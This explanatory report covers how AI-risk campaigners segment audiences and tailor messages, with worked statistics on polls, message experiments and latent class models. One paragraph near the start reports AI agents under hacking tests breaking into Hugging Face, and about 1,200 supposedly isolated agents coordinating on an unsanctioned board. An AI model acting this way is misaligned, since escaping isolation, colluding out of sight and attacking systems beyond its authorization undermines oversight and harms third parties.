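# Audience segmentation and the tailoring of AI risk messages to political and moral worldviews

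## What it means to segment an audience and tailor a message about AI risk

Audience segmentation means dividing a public into groups of people who think alike about an issue. Message tailoring means giving those groups different arguments for the same position. Marketers, health educators and climate campaigners have used both for decades, and people who warn about artificial intelligence now use them too, because people may distrust AI for different reasons. A churchgoing conservative in Texas may worry about her children's chatbot and a union member in Michigan about his job, so a leaflet that persuades the first could bore or annoy the second.

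Campaigners warn about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes very large, hard-to-reverse harm. They describe several ways this could happen. Someone could misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon. Developers could lose control of systems that act on their own. A government or company could use AI to concentrate power to an extreme degree. Present harm, by contrast, is the damage from AI that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, fraud or harm to children.

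Scientists, nonprofits and some people inside the AI companies campaign on catastrophic risk from AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and leading researchers and company heads signed it. PauseAI organizes street protests, and ControlAI lobbies legislators.

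Most of what these groups want needs legislation. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a webinar in November 2026 that existing liability law could address some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential one (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He also pointed to pre-release testing and incident reporting as safeguards. Legislators who favor such rules face well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties. Campaigners hope voters will offset this opposition. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) write in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of survey research, that society can adapt to some AI risks only if the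 public understands and supports the measures.

In 2026 AI danger became ordinary news. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In the November 3 midterms, the side opposed to data centers, which house AI's computers, won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

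### Segmenting, targeting, framing and tailoring

Campaigners and journalists often treat these four activities as one. To see how they differ, suppose a campaign wants a law requiring independent testers to examine powerful AI systems before companies release them.

The campaign first surveys a few thousand adults. A researcher then groups the respondents into segments based on similar patterns in their answers. A retired farmer and a young nurse belong to the same segment if both fear for local jobs, distrust technology companies and doubt that Washington will help. Segmenting describes people without persuading them, and the researcher may not intend to persuade anyone.

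Targeting means choosing whom to address. Our campaign can afford to reach only some people, so it might write to one segment, or to the constituents of a senator whose vote it needs. It might pick the people it thinks it can persuade or the people whose opinion a particular politician will notice, and these are often different groups.

A frame is the choice of which aspect of an issue, and which value, a message puts first. Framing is unavoidable because every letter has to open with something. The campaign can open its letter with parents who want to know what a product will do to their children, with companies that leave the public to pay for their mistakes, or with the danger that a foreign power steals an untested system. The proposed law stays the same in every version.

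Tailoring means giving different audiences different messages in support of the same position. A campaign that sends everyone the same letter about children has framed its case without tailoring it. If it sends that letter only to conservatives and writes to nobody else, it has targeted without tailoring. If it asks conservatives to support a testing law but asks progressives to support a ban on data centers, it isn't tailoring either, because it now holds two positions. Political campaigners usually tailor by matching the frame to an audience's outlook, sometimes using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

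Segmenting, targeting and tailoring rest on different assumptions, and a campaign can be right about one and wrong about another. A campaign that segments an audience assumes that the groups are stable enough to appear again in a new sample. If it targets a segment in order to persuade it, it assumes that the members will change their views. If it tailors a message to the segment, it makes the more demanding assumption that this message will persuade members more than a good general message would.

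### What polls show and what experiments show

Polls describe opinion at one moment. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of them thought AI was advancing too fast, about one in five thought the pace was right, only 2% thought it was too slow, and roughly one in five were not sure. Months later, as the midterms approached, the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked a similar question. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% answered "too fast," 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow."

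Those answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was unsure, most likely because the two polls offered different options. That difference is enough to shift the "about right" share by several points without any change in what people believe. It also makes it hard to say how the summer's events affected opinion. The "too fast" share looks flat from February to the autumn, but two polls with different questions cannot establish that. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask. Their review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, the vast majority of which cover what people think rather than what they feel or do.

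A single survey also cannot show whether an opinion changed people's votes, and this limit matters more for anyone who wants to persuade. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, in Talking Points Memo, reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults. Among people who opposed data centers in their own communities, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. The link held after the researchers adjusted for partisanship, ideology and demographics, and they cautiously suggest that the issue may have cost Republicans votes. Even after these adjustments, though, the same pattern could appear if people who had already chosen a Democrat then adopted that candidate's view of data centers, or if anger about electricity bills led people both to oppose data centers and to vote Democratic.

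A randomized message experiment can measure how a message affects opinion. The researcher randomly assigns people to see the message or not, then asks everyone the same question. Because assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The treatment effect is the difference in opinion between them.

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a test of our campaign's letter about children. Of the 500 who read it, 300 (60%) support the testing law, compared with 275 (55%) of the 500 who do not read it. The treatment effect is the difference, 5 percentage points. A campaign that polled only the readers might attribute all of their support to the letter, when 55% would have supported the law anyway. The 5 points are also a net figure. Perhaps 25 readers began to support the law, or perhaps 45 did and 20 turned against it.

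Chance in the random assignment could also have produced some of the gap. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary from one random assignment to another, is √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500), or about 3.1 points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −1 to +11 points. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and the researcher can be fairly confident that the letter had an effect.

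Tailoring is harder to test because researchers have to compare two messages that may both work. If a general letter moves conservatives by 4 points and a letter written for them moves them by 5, tailoring adds one point. To get a margin of error of one point on that comparison, researchers would need more than 18,000 conservatives for each letter. Small studies can detect that a message works, but they can rarely show whether a tailored one works slightly better.

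The word "persuadable" also gets its meaning from experiments, where it describes people whose opinions change when they see a message. Someone who tells a pollster "not sure" may be open to argument or may simply not care, and the answer is the same either way. Experiments have weaknesses too, because participants read a message to the end at a researcher's request, nobody argues back, and researchers usually ask for their opinions minutes later.

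### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the matters they think about and vote on. American concern about AI is high. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of the 5,062 adults surveyed from September 28 to October 4, 2026 were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many (48%) were very concerned that people who want work cannot find it, and far more (74%) were very concerned about gas and energy prices. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI development, but worry is common in both parties.

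Salience is lower, and how much lower depends on the question. When Pew asked registered voters in the same autumn survey to rate issues one by one, 44% said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from 57% to 68% for health care, education, immigration and foreign policy. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the eve of the election, in which 42% of registered voters called limits on data centers, a narrower topic, very important or the most important issue.

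Respondents who rate issues separately can call ten of them very important, but their answers change when they have to choose. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% named the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves little room for anything else. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in his post-election polling AI was "the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. He gave the figure at the webinar that Mills covered. Mills reports neither the sample size nor the wording, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain, but AI's low ranking fits the other polls. Buchanan said the same respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when he asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on.

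The ballot contests show how both findings can hold. In a vote on a local data center measure, people decide a single issue, and concern is enough to settle it. When they choose a member of Congress, they also consider prices, war and the president, which usually matter more to them than AI. A campaign message can therefore change what people think of a testing law and still leave politicians free to ignore them. An experiment that measures only agreement with the law will not reveal this problem.

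These elections are also weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than they may seem. When the August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Persily argues that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers. The exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives him some support, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Even so, the simplest interpretation of the results is that people voted mainly on present harm.

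General questions about "AI" are similarly ambiguous. Gottfried and colleagues found that about three in ten Americans think first of chatbots when they hear the term, while about one in ten think first of robots and science fiction. One person can also have both kinds of worry. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

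### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on segmenting and tailoring AI messages is American, and so is every poll described above. Dreksler and colleagues found that survey research is concentrated in North America and Europe, especially the United States and the United Kingdom, and that the Global South is "starkly underrepresented." People in China and India, where some data exist, are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons. Dreksler and colleagues caution against applying findings from one region to another.

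That caution applies especially to segments based on American political divisions. Other countries don't divide their voters into Republicans and Democrats, and a message about competition with China means something different in Nairobi or Jakarta than in Ohio. A campaigner in Britain can at least consult a fair number of British polls on general attitudes to AI, but many of them are old. The questions in the database used for the review date from 2014 to 2023, before the events of 2026.

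## How surveys divide the public into segments on AI

Researchers who segment the public on AI borrow heavily from work on climate opinion. In 2009 a team at Yale and George Mason universities published "Global Warming's Six Americas," which sorted American adults into the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive. The team grouped people by their beliefs about climate change, how risky they thought it was and which policies they wanted, and largely ignored age, income and party. The team repeated the survey over the years, so campaigners could track the size of each group.

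The Yale scheme inspired the *California AI Compass*, a 2025 survey by Diffusion, a research group that Daniel Stone directs. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) applied the approach to Britain and also drew on an Australian climate segmentation. Other researchers have segmented Americans using similar methods but different questions, and found different groups.

### Choosing and preparing the questions

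The questions researchers choose limit which groups they can find. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sets out each step of its segmentation. The researchers, who study transport at Texas State University, wanted to know whether people who worry about AI also worry about dangerous driving. They used nine questions from an August 2024 Pew survey. Six asked how concerned people were, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", about bias in AI decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three covered excitement versus concern about AI, trust in AI for important decisions, and whether regulation goes far enough. Excluding people who skipped any of the nine left 5,255 adults.

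The next step is to put the answers on comparable scales. Rafe and colleagues reversed the numbering of all nine questions so that a higher number always meant more concern, more distrust or more demand for regulation. When a method measures the distance between people, a question answered on a slider from 0 to 100 will far outweigh one answered on a scale from 1 to 5, so researchers usually convert each answer into the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the average.

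Researchers then need to reduce long surveys, because if they use ten questions about jobs and one about pandemics, the answers about jobs will mostly determine the groups. Factor analysis helps by finding questions whose answers rise and fall together and treating them as signs of one underlying attitude. Diffusion ran a factor analysis on questions about values, worldviews, risks and feelings about AI, and kept the questions most closely tied to each factor. Rafe and colleagues had only nine questions and used them all. Even nine questions allow 421,875 different patterns of answers, and their respondents gave 3,197 of them.

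### The latent class model

Latent class analysis is a statistical model that explains answer patterns by supposing that each respondent belongs to one of a few unobserved groups, or classes. Nobody in the survey reports which class they belong to, so the researcher infers it. Each class has a size and, for every question, a chance of giving each answer. The chance of seeing a particular pattern of answers is:

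P(pattern) = Σₖ πₖ × P(answer 1 | class k) × P(answer 2 | class k) × …

Here πₖ is the share of the public in class k, and Σₖ means adding up the results for all the classes.

Suppose the public has two classes, alarmed and relaxed, and a survey asks three yes-or-no questions. The chances of a "yes" are as follows.

| Question | Alarmed (40% of the public) | Relaxed (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI moving too fast? | 0.9 | 0.3 |
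| Do AI companies need stricter rules? | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Do you worry about your own job? | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A woman answers yes, yes and no. The chance that a randomly chosen person is alarmed and answers this way is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.0864. The chance that a person is relaxed and answers this way is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.0216. These add up to 0.108, so about 11% of the public answers this way. The woman's chance of being alarmed is therefore 0.0864 / 0.108, or 80%.

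Multiplying the chances assumes local independence, meaning that within a class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. For example, alarmed people who think AI is moving too fast are no more likely than other alarmed people to want stricter rules. Across the whole public, though, the two answers are correlated. In this example, 54% say yes to the question about speed and 44% to the question about rules. If the answers were unrelated, 24% would say yes to both, but 32% do. In the model, that whole gap comes from the mixture of two classes.

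With real data, researchers don't know these numbers in advance. They guess starting values, calculate each respondent's chance of belonging to each class, use those chances to re-estimate each class's size and answers, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. A bad first guess can lead to a poor solution, so Rafe and colleagues started from 500 random guesses and ran the best 50 to the end.

### Mixture models and k-means

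Latent class analysis is a type of mixture model. These models assume that a population contains several groups, each with its own typical answers. Latent class analysis is used for answers that fall into categories, such as "yes" or "very concerned." For a continuous measure, such as a concern score from 0 to 100, researchers usually describe each group's scores with a bell curve that has an average and a spread. They call this latent profile analysis or a Gaussian mixture model.

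K-means, which Diffusion used in California, is a simpler kind of clustering that involves no probabilities. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and a computer places that many center points among the respondents. It assigns each person to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. Suppose two groups have centers at 50 and 80 on the concern scale, and a man scores 64. K-means puts him in the group at 50. A mixture model with two equally large groups, each with a standard deviation of 10, gives him a 57% chance of being in that group and a 43% chance of being in the other.

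Neither k-means clustering nor latent class analysis proves that the groups exist. If concern were spread evenly from 0 to 100, k-means would still return as many groups as the researcher asked for. A latent class model can also divide a continuous range of opinion into separate groups.

### Picking the number of groups

A model with more groups can always fit the answers at least as closely, so researchers need a way to penalize complexity. The usual choice is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

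BIC = −2ℓ + p ln(n)

The log-likelihood, ℓ, measures how well the model fits the answers, p is the number of quantities estimated, and n is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. When Rafe and colleagues went from three groups to four, they had to estimate 31 more quantities: 30 for the new group's answers and one for its size. With 5,255 respondents, this raised the penalty for extra quantities by about 266 points. The better fit lowered the log-likelihood term by 1,394, so the BIC fell by 1,128, and the fourth group was worth adding.

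By the same rule, a fifth, sixth and seventh group were also worth adding, since the BIC was still falling slightly at seven groups, the most the researchers tried. They settled on four because the improvement shrank sharply after that, because one group in the five-group model held only 1.5% of the sample, and because four groups made sense to them. Those are common and defensible reasons, but another team with the same data could have defended a different number.

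The BIC may have kept improving as groups were added because local independence, the assumption that answers are unrelated within a group, failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Extra groups can account for the remaining correlations. Rafe and colleagues attribute these correlations to the shared answer scales and argue that the groups remain valid. However, if some people tick "extremely concerned" out of habit, the model will partly be sorting people by how they fill in surveys.

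Diffusion relied more openly on judgment. It tried four, five and six clusters, looked for recognizable profiles such as firm supporters, strong opponents and people with mixed views, and chose five clusters because they were the easiest to interpret. Stone used latent class analysis for Britain and considered both the BIC and interpretability, but he kept the Californian structure and split its disengaged group in two.

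### Assigning people and naming the groups

Researchers usually assign each respondent to their most likely class. In the worked example, this puts everyone who answers yes, yes and no in the alarmed class, though one in five of them doesn't belong there. Rafe and colleagues estimate that they placed about 89% of people correctly on average across their four groups.

Finding members of these segments outside the survey is harder. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict each person's group from age, sex, education, income, race, region, party, ideology and how often they drove. Together, these improved the model's fit by only 2.5% over knowing only the size of each group. A campaign with a list of voters' ages and parties therefore can't tell who belongs to which segment. It has to ask them, as Stone did when he recruited focus groups using the questions that best predicted membership.

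The researchers also choose the names of their segments, and the same name can describe very different people, so a campaigner who saw only the names might send different groups the same message. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) call a group "ambivalent" because its members see both high risks and high benefits in AI. The "AI Ambivalent" in Rafe and colleagues' study are the least concerned and most trusting of AI in the sample, and 44% are more excited than concerned.

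### The groups in each survey

Bao and colleagues applied latent class analysis to a nationally representative survey of 2,700 Americans, conducted in 2020, before chatbots became common. It asked about both the risks and the benefits of AI. TechEquity, the advocacy group that commissioned the Californian survey, summarized it in *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025). The 1,400 respondents included 400 extra Black, Asian American and "tech-savvy" adults, whom the researchers then weighted to match the state. Stone's British survey covered 2,911 adults.

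| Survey | Date | Method | Groups and their share of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, United States | 2020 | Latent class analysis | Negative 33.3%, ambivalent 28.5%, tepid 24.0%, ambiguous 7.5%, indifferent 6.6% |
| Rafe and colleagues, United States | August 2024 | Latent class analysis | Concerned Pragmatists 42.8%, Extreme Alarm 29.1%, Moderate Skeptics 17.5%, AI Ambivalent 10.6% |
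| Diffusion, California | April–May 2025 | Factor analysis, then k-means | Cautiously Disengaged 30%, Hopeful Regulators 23%, Alarmed Populists 19%, Market Optimists 14%, Pragmatic Skeptics 14% |
| Stone, United Kingdom | November–December 2025 | Latent class analysis | Disengaged Traditionalists 24.1%, Alarmed Populists 19.5%, Market Optimists 16.3%, Pragmatic Skeptics 16.3%, Hopeful Regulators 12.8%, Uncertain Middle 11.1% |

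In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses their answers to identify two promising audience segments, the Tech-Positive Urbanites and the World Guardians.

### Whether the surveys find the same groups

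All four surveys in the table found a large, worried group, which makes up about a fifth of the public in California and Britain and around 30% in the two national American surveys. They also found a smaller, fairly relaxed group, which may be similar across the surveys despite its different names. Men made up 66% of Market Optimists in both California and Britain, and in Rafe and colleagues' study they had roughly twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists.

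The groups also depend heavily on the questions asked. Rafe and colleagues asked mostly about concern, and their groups differ mainly in how concerned people are. On all six specific worries, Moderate Skeptics typically answered "somewhat concerned," Concerned Pragmatists "very concerned" and people in Extreme Alarm "extremely concerned." Those three groups contain 89% of the public. Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind as well as degree, and they note that Moderate Skeptics had the most doubts about AI driving, even though the two more worried groups were more concerned about AI in general. That difference was small. Campaigners can learn from these groups how worried people are, but not whether one group cares about jobs and another about privacy, which they need to know to tailor an argument.

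Diffusion also asked about values and worldviews, and its groups differ in more useful ways. Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators are both mostly male, mostly excited about AI and more likely than others to work in technology, but 70% of Hopeful Regulators preferred strong laws to trusting companies, compared with 48% of Market Optimists. A survey that asked only about feelings toward AI would probably have put them in one group.

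The British results are only weak confirmation of the Californian ones. Five of the six British groups closely match or share a name with a Californian group, but Stone directed both projects and deliberately kept the earlier structure. Groups with the same name can also differ greatly. In California, 69% of Pragmatic Skeptics had no college degree and 58% had used a popular chatbot. In Britain, 72% of Pragmatic Skeptics lived in professional or managerial households, the highest share of any group, and 82% had used AI tools. In California, 68% of Hopeful Regulators were excited about AI, compared with 42% in Britain. Alarmed Populists were similarly concerned in both places (96% in California and 97% in Britain), but most of the Californians lean Democratic, while the British ones split between the right-wing Reform UK and the left-wing Greens.

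Stone reports that his mindsets predict people's views on AI policy better than any demographic trait does. That is partly because he sorted people by their concern, excitement, trust, sense of pace and beliefs about who benefits from AI, which we would expect to be related to their views on regulation. Rafe and colleagues ran a harder test by leaving questions about driving out of the model and then comparing the groups' answers to them. People in Extreme Alarm also saw speeding, drunk driving and distracted drivers as bigger local problems. This suggests that the groups reflect a general tendency to worry or to choose the strongest answer.

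The Yale scheme was valuable because it asked a new sample the same questions year after year. None of these AI surveys has done that, so nobody can yet tell whether a Concerned Pragmatist of 2024 would still be one after the events of 2026.

### How little the segments say about catastrophic risk

None of the nine questions that Rafe and colleagues used mentions catastrophe. People in the Extreme Alarm segment worry most about impersonation and the misuse of personal information, and under the model each of them has a 94% chance of being "extremely concerned" about each. A campaign against catastrophic AI risk that counted this 29% of Americans as its base would be counting people who are afraid of fraud and snooping. Some of them may also fear losing control of AI, since worry about one danger seems to spread to others, but the survey can't show how many.

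The surveys by Diffusion and Stone asked about catastrophic risks, but those questions appear to have played little or no part in defining the groups. Stone says he built his segments from general attitudes to AI. His respondents also rated fourteen specific risks, and he places AI control of nuclear weapons and AI-made biological weapons among those that people fear but consider unlikely. TechEquity reports that in California, concern was 64% for deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) and 34% for AI taking control of nuclear weapons.

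The Alarmed Populists come closest to a segment that fears catastrophe. When Diffusion asked Californians to explain AI to a friend, 30% of the descriptions from this group drew on myth or science fiction, and one person called AI "capable of ending our civilization as we know it." These descriptions show what people picture when they hear "AI," but not how likely they think a catastrophe is or whether they would give anything up to prevent one. Researchers who want to segment the public by fear of catastrophe would have to ask those questions directly, because two people who worry equally about their jobs could give opposite answers.

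### Concerned segments and persuadable segments

A segment can be very concerned about AI without being persuadable, because its members may already support everything a campaign wants.

Diffusion calls Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists "concerned and persuadable" and advises campaigners to start with them. Yet 81% of Pragmatic Skeptics and 82% of Alarmed Populists already preferred strong laws to trusting companies, compared with 69% of the Cautiously Disengaged. Diffusion also says that Alarmed Populists need direction more than activation, which sounds like a plan to mobilize people who already agree. That may be the better use of a campaign's money, but testing it would mean measuring whether people act, for example by writing to a legislator, rather than whether they change their minds.

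Diffusion asked some questions both before and after people heard its messages. Net support for protecting civil rights in AI rules rose by 14 points among Alarmed Populists, the largest shift of any group on any policy. But on human oversight of AI decisions, gains were largest among the Cautiously Disengaged (9 points) and Market Optimists (7 points), two groups Diffusion had set aside, describing one as largely disengaged and the other as "locked in."

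Diffusion describes no control group that answered the questions twice without hearing the messages in between. People may change an answer because they have had more time to think or have guessed what the researchers hope to hear. Respondents also used a slider to rate how persuasive they found each message as it played, but people often rate an argument highly because they already agree with it. The Californian figures are a reasonable basis for choosing whom to test next, but they don't show that either recommended group is persuadable.

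Other researchers also call groups receptive or persuadable on similarly thin evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians as particularly receptive to messages about present harm, based on survey answers. They separately tested messages on 1,063 people, but that test compared themes such as jobs, children and extinction, not how far each segment moved. Stone calls British women a "large persuadable bloc," mainly because 17% of them don't know how they'll vote, compared with 5% of men, but being undecided between parties doesn't make someone open to argument about AI.

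Stone's survey includes one experiment that he reports by segment. He randomly divided respondents into three groups and asked how important it was for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. One group saw the plain question, another saw it with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the third saw it with "before China does" added. Among Alarmed Populists, 23% answered "extremely important" to the plain question and 45% to the version about the United States. If the three groups were equal in size, about 180 Alarmed Populists saw each version, and the margin of error on the 22-point difference is roughly 10 points either way. The effect is therefore probably real and large. Hopeful Regulators responded more to the version about China, which raised their figure from 34% to 49%, but they are a smaller group, so the margin is about 12 points. Neither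 version raised the figure among Market Optimists.

This is good evidence that segments can respond differently to the same words, but much weaker evidence about AI risk. Stone changed the wording of a question, so he may have changed what people thought he was asking without changing their minds. Also, someone who wants Britain to build its own AI may want it built quickly, with few safety rules.

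To find out whether a segment is persuadable on AI risk, a researcher would have to sort people into segments before showing them a message, because the message could change the answers that determine a person's segment. The researcher would then show the message to a random half of each segment and compare the treatment effects. The experiment would have to be large. With two segments of 1,000 people each, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points on each segment's treatment effect and nearly 9 on the difference between the two effects. The Californian survey had only about 200 Pragmatic Skeptics.

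## Why people adopt their group's view of a risk

Most people cannot check for themselves whether an AI system might escape its developers' control, so they rely on the judgment of others, often people who share their politics. Researchers explain this in several ways, with different implications for campaigners. If people follow leaders they trust, a campaigner should find a trusted leader to deliver the message. If they are protecting their standing among friends, or dislike the law the campaigner wants, a trusted leader may not be enough.

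### Following a party's lead

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media about where its supporters stand. For example, a Republican nurse might hear about a bill to license powerful AI systems but have no time to read it. She has usually agreed with her senator, so when he opposes the bill, she infers that she would oppose it too if she studied it. This shortcut is sensible because it takes her almost no effort and is probably more accurate than guessing. She will probably rely on it most when she knows little about the bill and when her party's leaders agree.

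*Party over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, showed how powerful party cues can be. Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a description of either a generous or a strict welfare program. When the parties weren't mentioned, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told students which party backed the program, they tended to support whatever their own party supported, even if they would otherwise have disliked it. They also denied that the endorsement had influenced them.

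Cues from party leaders don't necessarily stop people from listening to arguments. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), an experiment with 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 messages. Some participants learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed a message's position. The leader's view changed people's opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message had about the same effect whether or not participants knew their leader disagreed with it. They seemed to treat the argument and the leader's opinion as separate pieces of information.

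People who already hold a view may also keep it when their party disagrees. In September 2025 Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue, write down their position and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned which party the chatbot spoke for and whether it agreed with the participant. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, people came to see their party as further from their own position, and most of that shift remained at least four weeks later. Their own positions did not measurably change. However, a chatbot has less authority than a senator, and the participants had picked issues that mattered to them, on which party cues should have the least influence. The experiment covered political issues in general, so it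 is weak evidence of how people would respond to party cues on AI.

### Protecting a place in the group

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep one in good standing with one's group. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, developed much of the theory. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues explain the tendency as a response to incentives.

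People start to adopt their group's view of a risk when believing a factual claim marks them as belonging to one side. An ordinary member of the group then has little reason to get the facts right. If a rancher is wrong about climate change, his mistake has no noticeable effect on the climate, but if he disagrees with his neighbors, he may lose their trust, friendship or business. He therefore has a reason to accept evidence that supports the group's view and to look for flaws in evidence that doesn't, and he may do this without realizing it. This makes sense for each person, but when whole groups do it, it harms everyone because the public can't agree on the dangers it faces.

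Kahan and colleagues stress that factual beliefs rarely become badges of group membership. Americans don't divide by politics over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether cell phone radiation is a health risk, and on such questions most people's views end up close to the best available evidence. The theory therefore applies to AI only if beliefs about AI have become badges of membership, or are about to.

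Cue-following and identity protection can produce the same poll result, but different things would change it. The nurse relies on her senator for information, so she should change her mind if he does or if she learns more about the bill. The rancher already has access to information, and more of it may just help him defend his view.

### The nanotechnology experiment

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) examined how such a division might begin, using a technology that few people knew about. Nanotechnology means building things at the scale of atoms and molecules, and more than 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Earlier polls had found that people who knew more about it liked it more, so some researchers expected public support to grow as information spread.

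In December 2006 the researchers surveyed about 1,850 Americans. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better medicines and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles. Everyone rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant more benefit.

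The researchers also measured people's worldviews. Individualists want people to look after themselves with little interference, while communitarians put more weight on collective welfare. Hierarchs accept ranked social orders, and egalitarians want more equality between groups. The theory predicts that individualists and hierarchs will play down the risks of a technology, because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on business or challenge people in authority.

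| Group | Definition only | Definition plus risks and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information left the average almost unchanged but moved the groups in opposite directions. Nobody had told the participants what their party or community thought, so party cues cannot easily explain the result. This is worrying for anyone planning to educate the public about AI, because it suggests that a balanced leaflet could create a division among its readers.

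The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The largest swing between worldview groups, between people who were both hierarchical and individualist and communitarians of either kind, was 0.32 points on a 1-to-4 scale. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Even then, the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the loose 10% level. The gap between Republicans and Democrats grew by 0.12 points, which was not significant. Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become a political fight like nuclear power, though they didn't consider that inevitable. It has not become one on anything like that scale.

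A follow-up experiment looked at how people respond to messengers. According to a brief by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, opposing arguments divided people even when researchers presented them without an advocate. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reports that people's reactions to experts depended less on the experts' knowledge than on the values people thought the experts held. That finding supports campaigners' common practice of choosing a spokesperson whom the audience sees as one of its own.

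### Motivated numeracy and the attempts to repeat it

If people disagree about risks because they don't understand the evidence, those who are better with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They measured each participant's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers, and then showed them a small table of results from an invented study of either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

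The table was hard to read correctly. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version with these numbers.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (84%), so the cities with gun control did better. At a glance, gun control looks like a failure because 223 is the biggest number. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

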